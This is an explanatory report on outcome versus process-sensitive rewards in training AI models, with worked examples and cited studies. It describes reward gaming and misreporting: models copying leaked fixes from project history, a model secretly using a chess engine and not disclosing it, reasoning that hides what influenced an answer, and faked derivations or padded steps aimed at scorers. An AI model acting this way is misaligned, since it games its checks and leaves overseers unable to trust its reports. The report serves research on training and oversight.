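# Process-sensitive reward and reward gaming in the training of AI models

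## What a reward can depend on

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this method to turn a language model, which starts out only predicting text, into one that solves mathematics problems or repairs software. The reward may depend only on the model's final output, such as an answer, a proof or a program. It may also depend on how the model produced that output, such as the reasoning it wrote, the commands it ran, or the activity inside its network.

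The difference matters because training strengthens any behavior that raises the reward, whether or not it is wanted. A model can get full reward by cheating its way to a good result if the reward doesn't depend on the process. If it does, the model benefits from making its process look good, which is often easier than making it good.

### One round of training

Each training round starts with a prompt that states the task. The model responds with a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, including any reasoning it writes and any tools it uses. A scorer gives the rollout a numerical score, and an optimiser uses it to slightly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The next round starts with the updated model. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes separate workers that do these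 jobs in parallel. Generators produce rollouts, verifiers score them and trainers update the parameters.

The update itself is short enough to write down. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives its general shape as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes the token a (a word or piece of a word) after the text s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. Ψ measures how well things turned out. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

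Ψ is rarely the raw reward. Mistral's engineers have the model attempt each task several times and subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The result, called the rollout's advantage, is positive only if the rollout beat the average. Lambert notes that many algorithms of this type give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore affects the steps that led to the final program even when the reward depends only on whether that program passes its tests. If a passing rollout has a positive advantage, the update reinforces its sound deductions, its pointless detours, and even a command that opened a file containing the answer.

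The score can come from an ordinary program. Mistral's verifier runs submitted code against 20 randomly chosen tests, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference. Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model. This is typically a language model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of text.

### Two routes to the same program

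Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes a reasoning rollout as (x, z₁, …, z_T, y), where x is the task, z₁ to z_T are the intermediate steps and y is the final answer. A scorer has only some evidence of the steps, which this report calls the process record and writes as z. An outcome reward is a function R(x, y) of the task and the output alone. A process reward also uses the steps. It is process-sensitive, written R(x, z, y), if two rollouts on the same task can end in the same output and still receive different total rewards. Some process rewards are not process-sensitive. For example, if the step rewards add up to 1 for every rollout on a task with the same output, whether they are split as 0.2 and 0.8 or as 0.5 and 0.5, the steps only change when the reward arrives.

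Suppose a model must write a program from a specification, and hidden tests check the result. Two rollouts submit identical programs, but in one the model derived the program from the specification, and in the other it copied a leaked answer it found in the project's files. Because the programs are identical, any outcome reward must give both rollouts the same score, however good the tests are.

Something close to this happens in practice. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes transcripts from SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, in which models read the project's later history, found the human programmers' fix, and copied it verbatim.

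An example with four rollouts on one task shows how each kind of reward affects training. The rollouts are the honest derivation, the copy, and two failures. A passing program earns 1 and a failing program earns 0. The process-sensitive rewards subtract a penalty when the process record shows copying.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with a deduction of 1 | Advantage | Reward with a deduction of 0.3 | Advantage |
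|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived, passes | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.575 |
| Copied, passes | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.7 | +0.275 |
| Each failure | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.425 |

Under the outcome reward, the model learns to copy as fast as it learns to derive. The full deduction gives the copy the same reward as a failed attempt. With the small deduction, the copy scores below the derivation but still has a positive advantage, so training keeps making copying more likely. In this group, that happens with any deduction under two-thirds. On a harder task, where most attempts fail, it takes a larger deduction to stop training from reinforcing the copy.

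All of this assumes that somebody can tell from the transcript which rollout copied. Mohl and colleagues instructed language models to spot such problems and compared these automated readers with human reviewers across several benchmarks. For cases where a model had access to the answer, the reader based on GPT-5.4 caught about 70% of those the humans confirmed and wrongly flagged about 16% of clean transcripts. The one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. The team did not try to get the best performance from either reader, and stronger models exist now. Still, used as part of a reward, the GPT-5.4 reader would have penalized roughly one in six clean rollouts.

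The designer of a process-sensitive reward must also decide what counts as copying. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) draws this line for coding models working in real software repositories. It counts listing a project's full history with a routine command as honest, even if this happens to turn up later changes, because engineers do it all the time. Searching the version-control system's raw storage for a deleted fix is not considered honest. Reproducing a fix from memory of the training data is, since the model had that knowledge before the run began, though other designers could reasonably decide this last case differently.

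### Rewards that already depend on the process

Developers routinely use mild process-sensitive rewards. In *Magistral*, a response in the right format earns 0.1 and a correct answer another 0.9. The model earns a further 0.1 if the problem, its reasoning and its answer are all in one language. If two rollouts give the same correct French answer to a French question, the one that reasoned in French earns 1.1 and the one that drifted into English while reasoning earns 1.0. Mistral added this term because its early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

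Length penalties are more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear penalty that favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. *FrogNano* (2026), about a small coding model, gives a successful rollout the full reward of 1 if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number, n. The constant α sets how steep the penalty is, and n includes tokens from reasoning and tool commands as well as the answer.

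Rewarding shorter solutions can also make correct work less likely. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on a model named Metis-1.6, describes a rule that gave a correct rollout 1 if it was no longer than the median correct rollout in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. On an easy task, where every attempt succeeds, the average reward lies between 0.5 and 1, so every longer solution gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely, however valid its reasoning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The model's developers hid the written reasoning from the model that judged the answers, but the reward still depended on the reasoning's length, so it was not an outcome reward. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning altogether.

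### Outcome and process reward models

Research on mathematical reasoning often uses the term outcome reward model (ORM), though its meaning varies. An ORM is a trained model that scores finished solutions. Its developers collect many solutions, label each by whether the final answer was right, and train the model to predict the label. In the version that Lambert treats as standard, the ORM makes a prediction at every token, with the same label copied across the whole solution. The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out is labeled correct at every token.

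A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In training, each step has a label, commonly 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect, and the model learns to predict it at the end of the step. The names come from the first studies to compare process and outcome rewards, in 2022 and 2023.

Authors disagree about what an ORM takes as input. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes ORMs as judging only final answers, while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes them as evaluating the whole response, including the reasoning. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM so broadly that an ORM counts as a trivial PRM with a single step. The word "outcome" describes where an ORM's training labels came from, not what its score depends on. An ORM that reads the whole solution can give different scores to two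 solutions with the same final answer, perhaps because one resembles solutions that tended to go wrong in its training data. If the user receives only the final answer, that ORM supplies a process-sensitive reward.

A process reward is not process-sensitive if it scores only steps that are part of the output. When a model delivers a derivation or a proof, the steps are part of its output, just as the steps of a worked solution are part of what a student hands in. A PRM that scores those steps computes a function of x and y, so it gives identical outputs identical scores. Mistral's model is instructed to write a rough draft of its thoughts, followed by a self-contained summary with the critical steps. Scoring the steps in the summary means scoring the output, while scoring the draft means scoring the process record. In the example of the identical programs, the honest rollout and the copy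 differ only in what the model did not submit.

### Who produces the record

A process record can consist of written reasoning, logged actions or internal activations, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

A model produces its written reasoning (its chain of thought) one token at a time, by the same mechanism that produces its answers, and nothing forces that reasoning to match whatever determined the output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put misleading hints into prompts. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced a model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The reasoning is still much more informative than the answer alone. Where the reasoning did acknowledge the hint, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In the running example, a model that copied the program could write a plausible derivation afterwards,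 or not mention the file.

The software around the model logs its actions. According to Gui, the model only returns text, some of which requests a command. A separate program, the harness, executes the command and adds the result to the history. Because the model does not write the log, it could falsify the log only if it had access to it. This makes a log the best evidence in the copying case, where it should show the model opening the leaked file. But a log still has gaps. Mohl and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which the model used a secret key that no earlier command had uncovered, apparently from memory. Neither the automated readers nor the human reviewer could settle whether that was a violation.

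Internal activations are the numbers that a network computes as it runs. They aren't written as an explanation, so researchers have to train a small classifier, called a probe, to interpret them, and much of the risk of error comes from that interpretation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that probes could detect the steps of a model's security reasoning in its activations, with average scores between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers had fed the written reasoning back into the model as input, so a successful probe might show only that the model had read about a step, not that it had used the step to reach its answer. The probes' advantage over classifiers that worked from the text was no greater for the model's own reasoning than for a different model's. Altering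 the activations along the direction that a probe had found could change the answer, which is stronger evidence that the model used what the probe detected.

These records are often stored in one file. Gui's traces, for example, include the model's thinking next to its commands and their results. A reward computed from such a file has the weaknesses of whichever part it relies on.

### Gaming and tampering

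Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to a gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. The proxy gives many different behaviours the same score, so a sound proof and a fabricated argument may score equally well. Training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. An outcome reward gives the same score to every z that leads to the same output.

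Whether the copied program counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted a working program, the copy is as good as one the model wrote itself. But the purpose of training is usually to produce a model that can write programs. In that case, the model got the reward without showing that ability, and it will fail when there is no leaked answer to find.

Reward tampering is a narrower category, in which the model interferes with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes altering the reward function, for instance by editing its code, from corrupting the information that goes into it. In the paper's example of corrupted input, a self-driving car with a working reward function stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear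 to be at its destination.

A falsified process record fits that description once the reward depends on the record. When the model that copies the program writes a fake derivation, the fake is dishonest and might fool a human reader, but under R(x, y) it has no effect on the score. Under R(x, z, y) the derivation is an input to the reward function, so faking it is the same kind of act as making the GPS report the wrong place. By adding z to the reward, the designers made the fake a way of tampering and gave the model something to gain from it, even though the model itself had not changed.

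Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming in their introduction but later call input tampering a specific kind of gaming, and the second usage suits process records better. They also accept that the link between the world and the reward function's input can vary somewhat without tampering, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. Written reasoning often varies in similarly innocent ways. A model that writes tersely or leaves out a step it found obvious has falsified nothing. Leaving out the leaked file because mentioning it would lower its reward is worse, though the two records may look much alike.

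## Arguments for and against scoring identical outputs differently

The honest rollout and the copy end in the same program. The simplest argument for giving them the same reward is that a program's usefulness does not depend on how it was written. A customer who wanted only this program could delete both transcripts and lose nothing. The argument rests on the premise that a reward should measure what the user receives, and on the uncontroversial premise that identical programs do identical things.

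How an output was produced matters to some users. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company DeepMind, gives the example of question answering, where a user can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources. But the model can include the sources in its answer, and an outcome reward can then score them.

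The first premise is weaker, because in training developers throw the program away and keep the updated model. They therefore need to know how each reward changes the model.

### Habits

One argument for scoring identical outputs differently depends on three assumptions: an update strengthens everything the model did in a successful rollout, the model will then behave the same way on other tasks, and that behavior will be unwanted there.

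The first assumption holds for common training methods such as GRPO. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage.

Researchers can test whether the habit spreads by varying the reasoning behind a fixed output. The result also depends on the kind of habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Where hunting down old fixes brought no reward, a model with a reflex for it would continue, while a model that pursued reward flexibly would stop. This argument assumes that the habit is a reflex, and the essay classes many of the faults that people report in current models as reflexes.

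Outcome rewards can strengthen good habits in the same way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at locating the first mistake in it. On records of AI agents at work, their accuracy at locating that mistake rose by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for two reasoning models and by 2.5 for a third model. The gains were smaller than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer typically means checking each step, whereas an agent can fail by leaving something out or searching in the wrong place, with no clearly invalid step to find. So the worry about habits is least serious where careful work is the easiest way to a right answer, and more serious where there is an easier way, such as copying from a leaked answer file.

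A designer who accepts the worry can still keep the two rewards equal. The method in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* multiplies the rollout's advantage at each turn by a weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is less than 1 and the weights average 1. With ε at 0.8, the turn that opened the leaked file could get a weight of 0.2, which would cut its advantage from +0.5 to +0.1. Because every weight is positive, that advantage can't fall below zero, so training would still reinforce the copying, but more slowly.

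### What a badly reached answer predicts

When a model reaches a right answer by a bad process, it may be more likely to make errors on tasks it hasn't seen. If so, the processes behind identical outputs provide information about the model that an outcome reward ignores.

Mathematics has clear examples of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards, and sorted the unsound solutions into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The same method wrongly turns 36/63 into 1. Another type is the "miracle step", where the right answer appears without justification after muddled working.

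To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers, which would not help it on a new problem. Larger models also reasoned unsoundly on some questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them unsoundly. This happened in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025.

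The evidence from coding is more mixed. Jain of Cursor, a company that makes coding software, describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real software projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving one in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

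Most of the right answers, then, carried over to a setting without look-up, though some did not. If both of the Opus figures describe the same runs, retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval. Copying by a strong model is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the work, and better evidence of what it will do when an answer is available.

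Cursor's remedy, removing the leaked answers, is also a reply to the argument for scoring identical outputs differently. The model then has to derive the program, and ordinary tests measure whether it can, so designers don't have to judge how the model reached its answer. This works only for leaks the designers know about.

### Harm along the way

The argument for process-sensitive rewards that is hardest to reject outright is that a rollout can do things that designers care about but the output doesn't show. It can delete another user's data, run up a large bill or break a rule, and still submit the same program as a rollout that did none of these things.

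Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, describes how a model might take a small harmful action that nobody notices, such as slightly manipulating someone. If the action helps with the task, training reinforces it, and later versions of the model do it more often and more skilfully.

The identical programs are a borderline case. Reading the leaked file damaged nothing, so it was harmful only if it broke an existing rule.

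Designers can often score the harm a run caused instead of the steps the model took. After the run, a program can check whether another user's data is still there and how large the bill was. This reward is still process-sensitive, but nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning. It can't penalize misconduct that leaves no trace in the final state of the system.

Some gaps in an outcome reward can be addressed without looking at the process. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the automated tests. Where the faults are in the submitted code, a better outcome reward could catch them.

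### Steps that people can judge

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made the best-known case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, a research organisation that was developing an AI research assistant. They base their argument on tasks whose outcomes come too late to check, or never come, such as forecasts decades ahead, policy decisions and theoretical research. They assume that people can divide such a task into short steps that make sense on their own, and that people can judge or demonstrate those steps.

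Supporters of scoring identical outputs differently mostly use examples of human work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, check each one's population, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail and summarise the rest. If two such reviews both conclude that the supplements help, but one skipped the check for bias, readers have less reason to believe that review's conclusion.

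Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue from safety. Outcome measures don't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system will raise the measure in whatever way is easiest, which could include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. People may be able to avoid this if they understand what each part of the system does. They concede that developers have a strong incentive to train all the parts together, because this can almost always improve any single metric, but the parts then stop having separate meanings.

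OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims that process supervision teaches a model to write reasoning that people approve of, whereas outcome supervision may reward a process that people would reject. The experiments behind the announcement did not test this claim. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on labelled steps and used them to choose among finished solutions, but deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels can produce a good reward model, but not how training with that reward model would affect a model's reasoning.

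Byrnes objects that judging steps only moves the problem, and he calls the label "process-based" almost a shell game. If a model thinks privately for some time and then prints a proposed step, that step is part of the visible process but also the outcome of a hidden one.

None of this justifies penalising the copied program, because hidden tests can already check it. Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument treats good steps as evidence of a good result, so it gives less support for scoring identical outputs differently when there is better direct evidence about the result.

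### Methods that nobody would have approved

Scoring a model's steps requires judges who can recognise a good step, and a better method may look wrong to them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that training a model to reproduce human reasoning limits its performance to the level of the human examples and keeps it from finding better routes that people would not take. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* quotes the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who argue that an agent cannot discover strategies that experts underrate if those experts score its actions by judging them in advance. For example, Uesato and colleagues note that designers can optimise a computer chip's layout by measuring its power use and area, whereas supervising the process would take detailed expert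 knowledge of chip layout.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and a fixed response format, and put no constraint on the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A model can evidently learn good methods without anyone approving its steps. The result doesn't show that a process reward would have blocked those methods, since that would take a second training run with such a reward.

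The objection is strongest against rewards for resembling a human solution. A designer can instead penalise a few specified acts and allow everything else. Suppose a model writes the program by generating thousands of odd variants and testing each against the specification. A reward for recognisable derivations would lower its score, but a penalty for opening the leaked file would not. Even step labels can leave some room for different methods. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid biasing them towards one path.

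DeepSeek did add a reward for the reasoning itself when training the later R1 model, based on the share of words that were in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

### What the record can prove

A deduction for copying also requires the scorer to distinguish copying from honest work. A match with the known answer doesn't prove copying. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind the original benchmark, investigated one entry and found 16 of its 500 solutions identical to the human fix but saw nothing suspicious about them. A match can also come from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. When a model recalls a fix from memory, its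 log won't show it opening a file.

Written reasoning can also mislead a scorer when the model hasn't cheated. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if they use two on each of three daily outings. The model multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, and correctly answered 12, but it explained that "there are 2 days in a day". A scorer that reads this nonsensical explanation would mark the solution down, though the model may well have done the calculation properly.

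Uncertain evidence can still be useful, because a reward only has to be right often enough that the model does better by working honestly. A log showing that the model opened the leaked file before writing any code is strong evidence of copying. It isn't conclusive, because a model might read the file and then solve the problem another way. A reward that penalized opening the file would also penalize that model.

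The more serious problem is that the model writes much of the record itself. Byrnes expects that scoring a model's explanations will make them more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them. Some developers therefore prefer to leave written reasoning unscored, so that it stays useful for catching misconduct.

One reply is that outcome rewards also encourage persuasion whenever a person judges the output. Another is that some forms of process supervision remove a different incentive. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that could raise its satisfaction ratings by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead score each action by itself, later changes in their preferences don't affect the reward for the action that caused them, so training doesn't favour such steering. Byrnes accepts that misleading an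 auditor about a proposed step is much less bad than manipulating one into helping an AI escape. This doesn't help with the copied program, however, because the auditor would be scoring the false derivation itself.

### What counts as a legitimate method

Designers must also say which methods they object to, and their instructions may be less clear than they think. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested this with chess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs, and only a win scored. The model also had access to Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. It used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final output.

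Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition of the phrase as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. The model read the definition at the start of each of five attempts, never used the engine, and lost every game.

Shorter wordings worked almost as well. Hoang tried 41 of them and ran the five most promising another ten times each. Asking about the model's "own reasoning" instead of its "ability" reduced engine use to one game in ten. A definition consisting only of the words "Your own knowledge" reduced it to three in ten.

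Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original test could not distinguish the two. A model trained to use tools might reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. That reading is plausible but unproven, because the definition may have cleared up a real ambiguity or may have reminded the model of a rule it would otherwise have ignored. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, objects that needing such precise instructions is itself the danger. Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an AI has to know in advance that it will do what they meant.

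Test designers tell human players what help they may use. For example, when Epoch AI, a research group, asked people to solve chess puzzles for comparison with AI models, it told them to work alone, without AI or a chess engine.

The ambiguity matters for rewards because a deduction doesn't come with an explanation. If training had penalised engine use under the original instructions, the model might have learned to play its own moves when someone tests its chess, but it might also have learned to avoid tools in general or to hide its use of them. Stating the rule first makes the intended lesson more likely, though it doesn't guarantee it. Long's objection is a reason to leave some rules unstated, since a model that loses reward only for breaking stated rules gets no practice at inferring unstated ones. Training could include both kinds of task, but only if careful people would agree on the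 unstated rule. Most would agree that a test of chess ability rules out engines, but they might not agree on whether a model may use a fix it finds in a project's public history.

### Where each side is strongest

Uesato and colleagues suggest that, as a general rule, outcome feedback tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits other tasks. In one economic model, even an accurate measure of the result can reveal little about the work that produced it.

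*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) models an analyst who writes a report, reviewers who revise it, and an employer who wants to reward careful early work that nobody can observe. Care adds Δ₀ to the probability that the first report is right. Reviewers preserve a right report with probability S and repair a wrong one with probability R. Care therefore adds Δ₀(S − R) to the probability that the final report is right, and Δ₀(S + R − 1) to the probability that the two reports agree. If both quantities are positive and R is at least one half, agreement between the reports is at least as good a sign of care as a correct final report.

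If Δ₀ = 0.2, S = 0.95 and reviewers repair 80% of wrong reports, care raises the chance of a right final report by only 3 percentage points, but the chance of agreement by 15. If they repair only 20%, care raises the chance of a right final report by 15 points and the chance of agreement by 3. A coding agent whose later debugging fixes most of its early mistakes resembles the first case, where a passing program is weak evidence of how carefully the agent began. But Ye's reviewers are separate from the analyst, whereas an agent that wrote both the first draft and the final version could earn a reward for agreement by never revising anything.

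The case for equal rewards is strongest when the output can be checked completely, unfamiliar methods might be better, and the only record of the process is the model's own account. The case for process-sensitive rewards is stronger when the conduct itself does damage or breaks a stated rule, and when the evidence comes from a record the model can't write. DeepSeek made a similar division when it trained R1 on general requests. Its helpfulness scorer read only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while its harmlessness scorer also read the reasoning.

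A deduction for the copied program is easy to defend if the instructions prohibited using the file and the log shows that the model opened it before writing any code. If the instructions didn't mention the file and the only evidence is a derivation that seems to have been added afterward, the deduction is hard to defend.

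## Theory of step rewards: when they change the goal and when they only speed learning

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost none of them on the way back.

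Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which gives 100. If every earlier move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Going straight to the goal earns 106, so after 107 of these round trips the agent has earned more than that without reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonuses.

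### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Let s be the state, which for a bicycle is its position and for a language model is the task plus everything written so far. A function Φ, called the potential, gives each state a number, typically an estimate of how promising it is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

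F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the bonus is simply the rise in potential.

Now add up the bonuses over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting the i-th by γⁱ:

Σ γⁱ [γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the model enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. The model can't affect Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the rollout starts, but it does affect Φ(s_N) because its choices determine where the rollout ends.

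In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which that last term makes the worse ending score higher. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. With the bonus included, the first totals 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the second is higher for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero wherever a rollout stops. Every rollout from the same start then gains the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the best policies (ways of choosing actions) stay the best. Klassen adds that the value of every policy shifts by this same constant, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

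Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other bonus for moves between states may make a worse policy score highest, unless it only rescales the whole reward or the designer knows something more about the task. Such a bonus doesn't always do harm. One that ruined the bicycle's training might be safe in a task where nothing can go in circles.

The potential Φ doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that policies keep their order however wrong Φ is, even if it changes during training. But *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if developers update the potential together with the model. The sum above suggests how to reconcile the two. The terms cancel as long as the value subtracted on leaving a state is the same as the value added on entering it, which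 is no longer true if an update to Φ changes that value in between.

### What this means for identical outputs

A potential-based bonus is a process reward, but it isn't process-sensitive if its potential Φ is zero at the end. The honest rollout and the one that copies from the leaked file start from the same task, so the bonus adds the same total to both. This holds for any value of Φ in the state where the file is open. If Φ is very low there, the model loses reward on opening the file and gets all of it back by the end.

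A reward that scores the two rollouts differently can't have this form, and it changes the goal. Deriving and copying used to earn the same full marks, and now copying earns less. The deduction is meant to do this, but it can lower the success rate when honest work is less reliable. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time when it derives the program and always succeeds when it copies. If copying incurs a deduction of d, the average reward is 0.6 for deriving and 1 − d for copying, so deriving scores higher only if d is above 0.4. With a deduction that large, training favors deriving even though it fails four times in ten. The designer may want that when the alternative is copying, but if the deduction falls on an unfamiliar but legitimate method, training produces a model that is simply worse at the task.

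Designers can also change the goal by accident. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus for the quality of a model's reasoning and states a theorem that the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. But the bonuses over a complete response add up to its final quality score, which is the final potential that Grześ requires to be zero. Two responses with the same answer can therefore earn different total rewards.

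### Speed, and a little more than speed

A cancelling bonus can change how soon the model gets feedback on a step. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, among learners that keep a running estimate of how good each action is, one that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ built into its estimates. The bonus therefore works like prior knowledge, which speeds learning if it is right and slows it if it is wrong. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the best total reward still obtainable from each state. For a mathematics problem, a practical substitute is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from its current point in the solution.

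Training also stops after a limited number of updates, and when several policies tie for best, Φ's influence early in training may determine which one the model learns. A potential that is high when the model has written its own derivation might lead it to derive programs before it finds the leaked file. But once it found the file, copying would earn just as much reward, so the reward would not discourage it from switching.

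Some training methods can cancel the benefit of these bonuses. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), if a trainer adds up each rollout's bonuses before subtracting the group's average, the subtraction removes the constant −Φ(s₀) and the bonus has no effect. The bonus affects training only if it is applied to individual steps. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, bases its reward on how using a tool changes whether the model can answer correctly. Because it applies this signal to whole rollouts and groups, the paper presents the connection with Ng and colleagues' theorem as a soundness argument, not a guarantee.

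### The arithmetic of padding

Suppose a scorer gives 0.2 points for each step it approves and 1 point for a right answer. A correct solution with five approved steps gets 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.0 points, while a wrong solution padded to twenty approved steps gets 20 × 0.2 = 4.0. The padding needn't contain mistakes, since restating the question or checking a sum twice is an acceptable step.

At this rate, any wrong solution with more than ten approved steps earns more than the correct one. A smaller bonus only raises the number of approved steps a wrong solution needs. At 0.02 per step, the correct solution earns 1.1 and a wrong one needs 56 approved steps to earn more, which is not many for a model that can write thousands of words.

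The same bonus takes potential form if Φ is 0.2 times the number of approved steps so far, and zero once the model has submitted its answer. With γ = 1, each approved step still earns 0.2 immediately, but submitting the answer subtracts all the bonuses collected so far.

| Rollout | Step bonuses | Change at submission | Answer reward | Total with plain bonuses | Total in potential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
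| Correct, 5 steps | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, padded to 20 steps | +4.0 | −4.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, padded to 20 steps | +4.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The charge must also apply when a rollout ends by hitting a length limit. Otherwise the model could keep its 4.0 by never answering.

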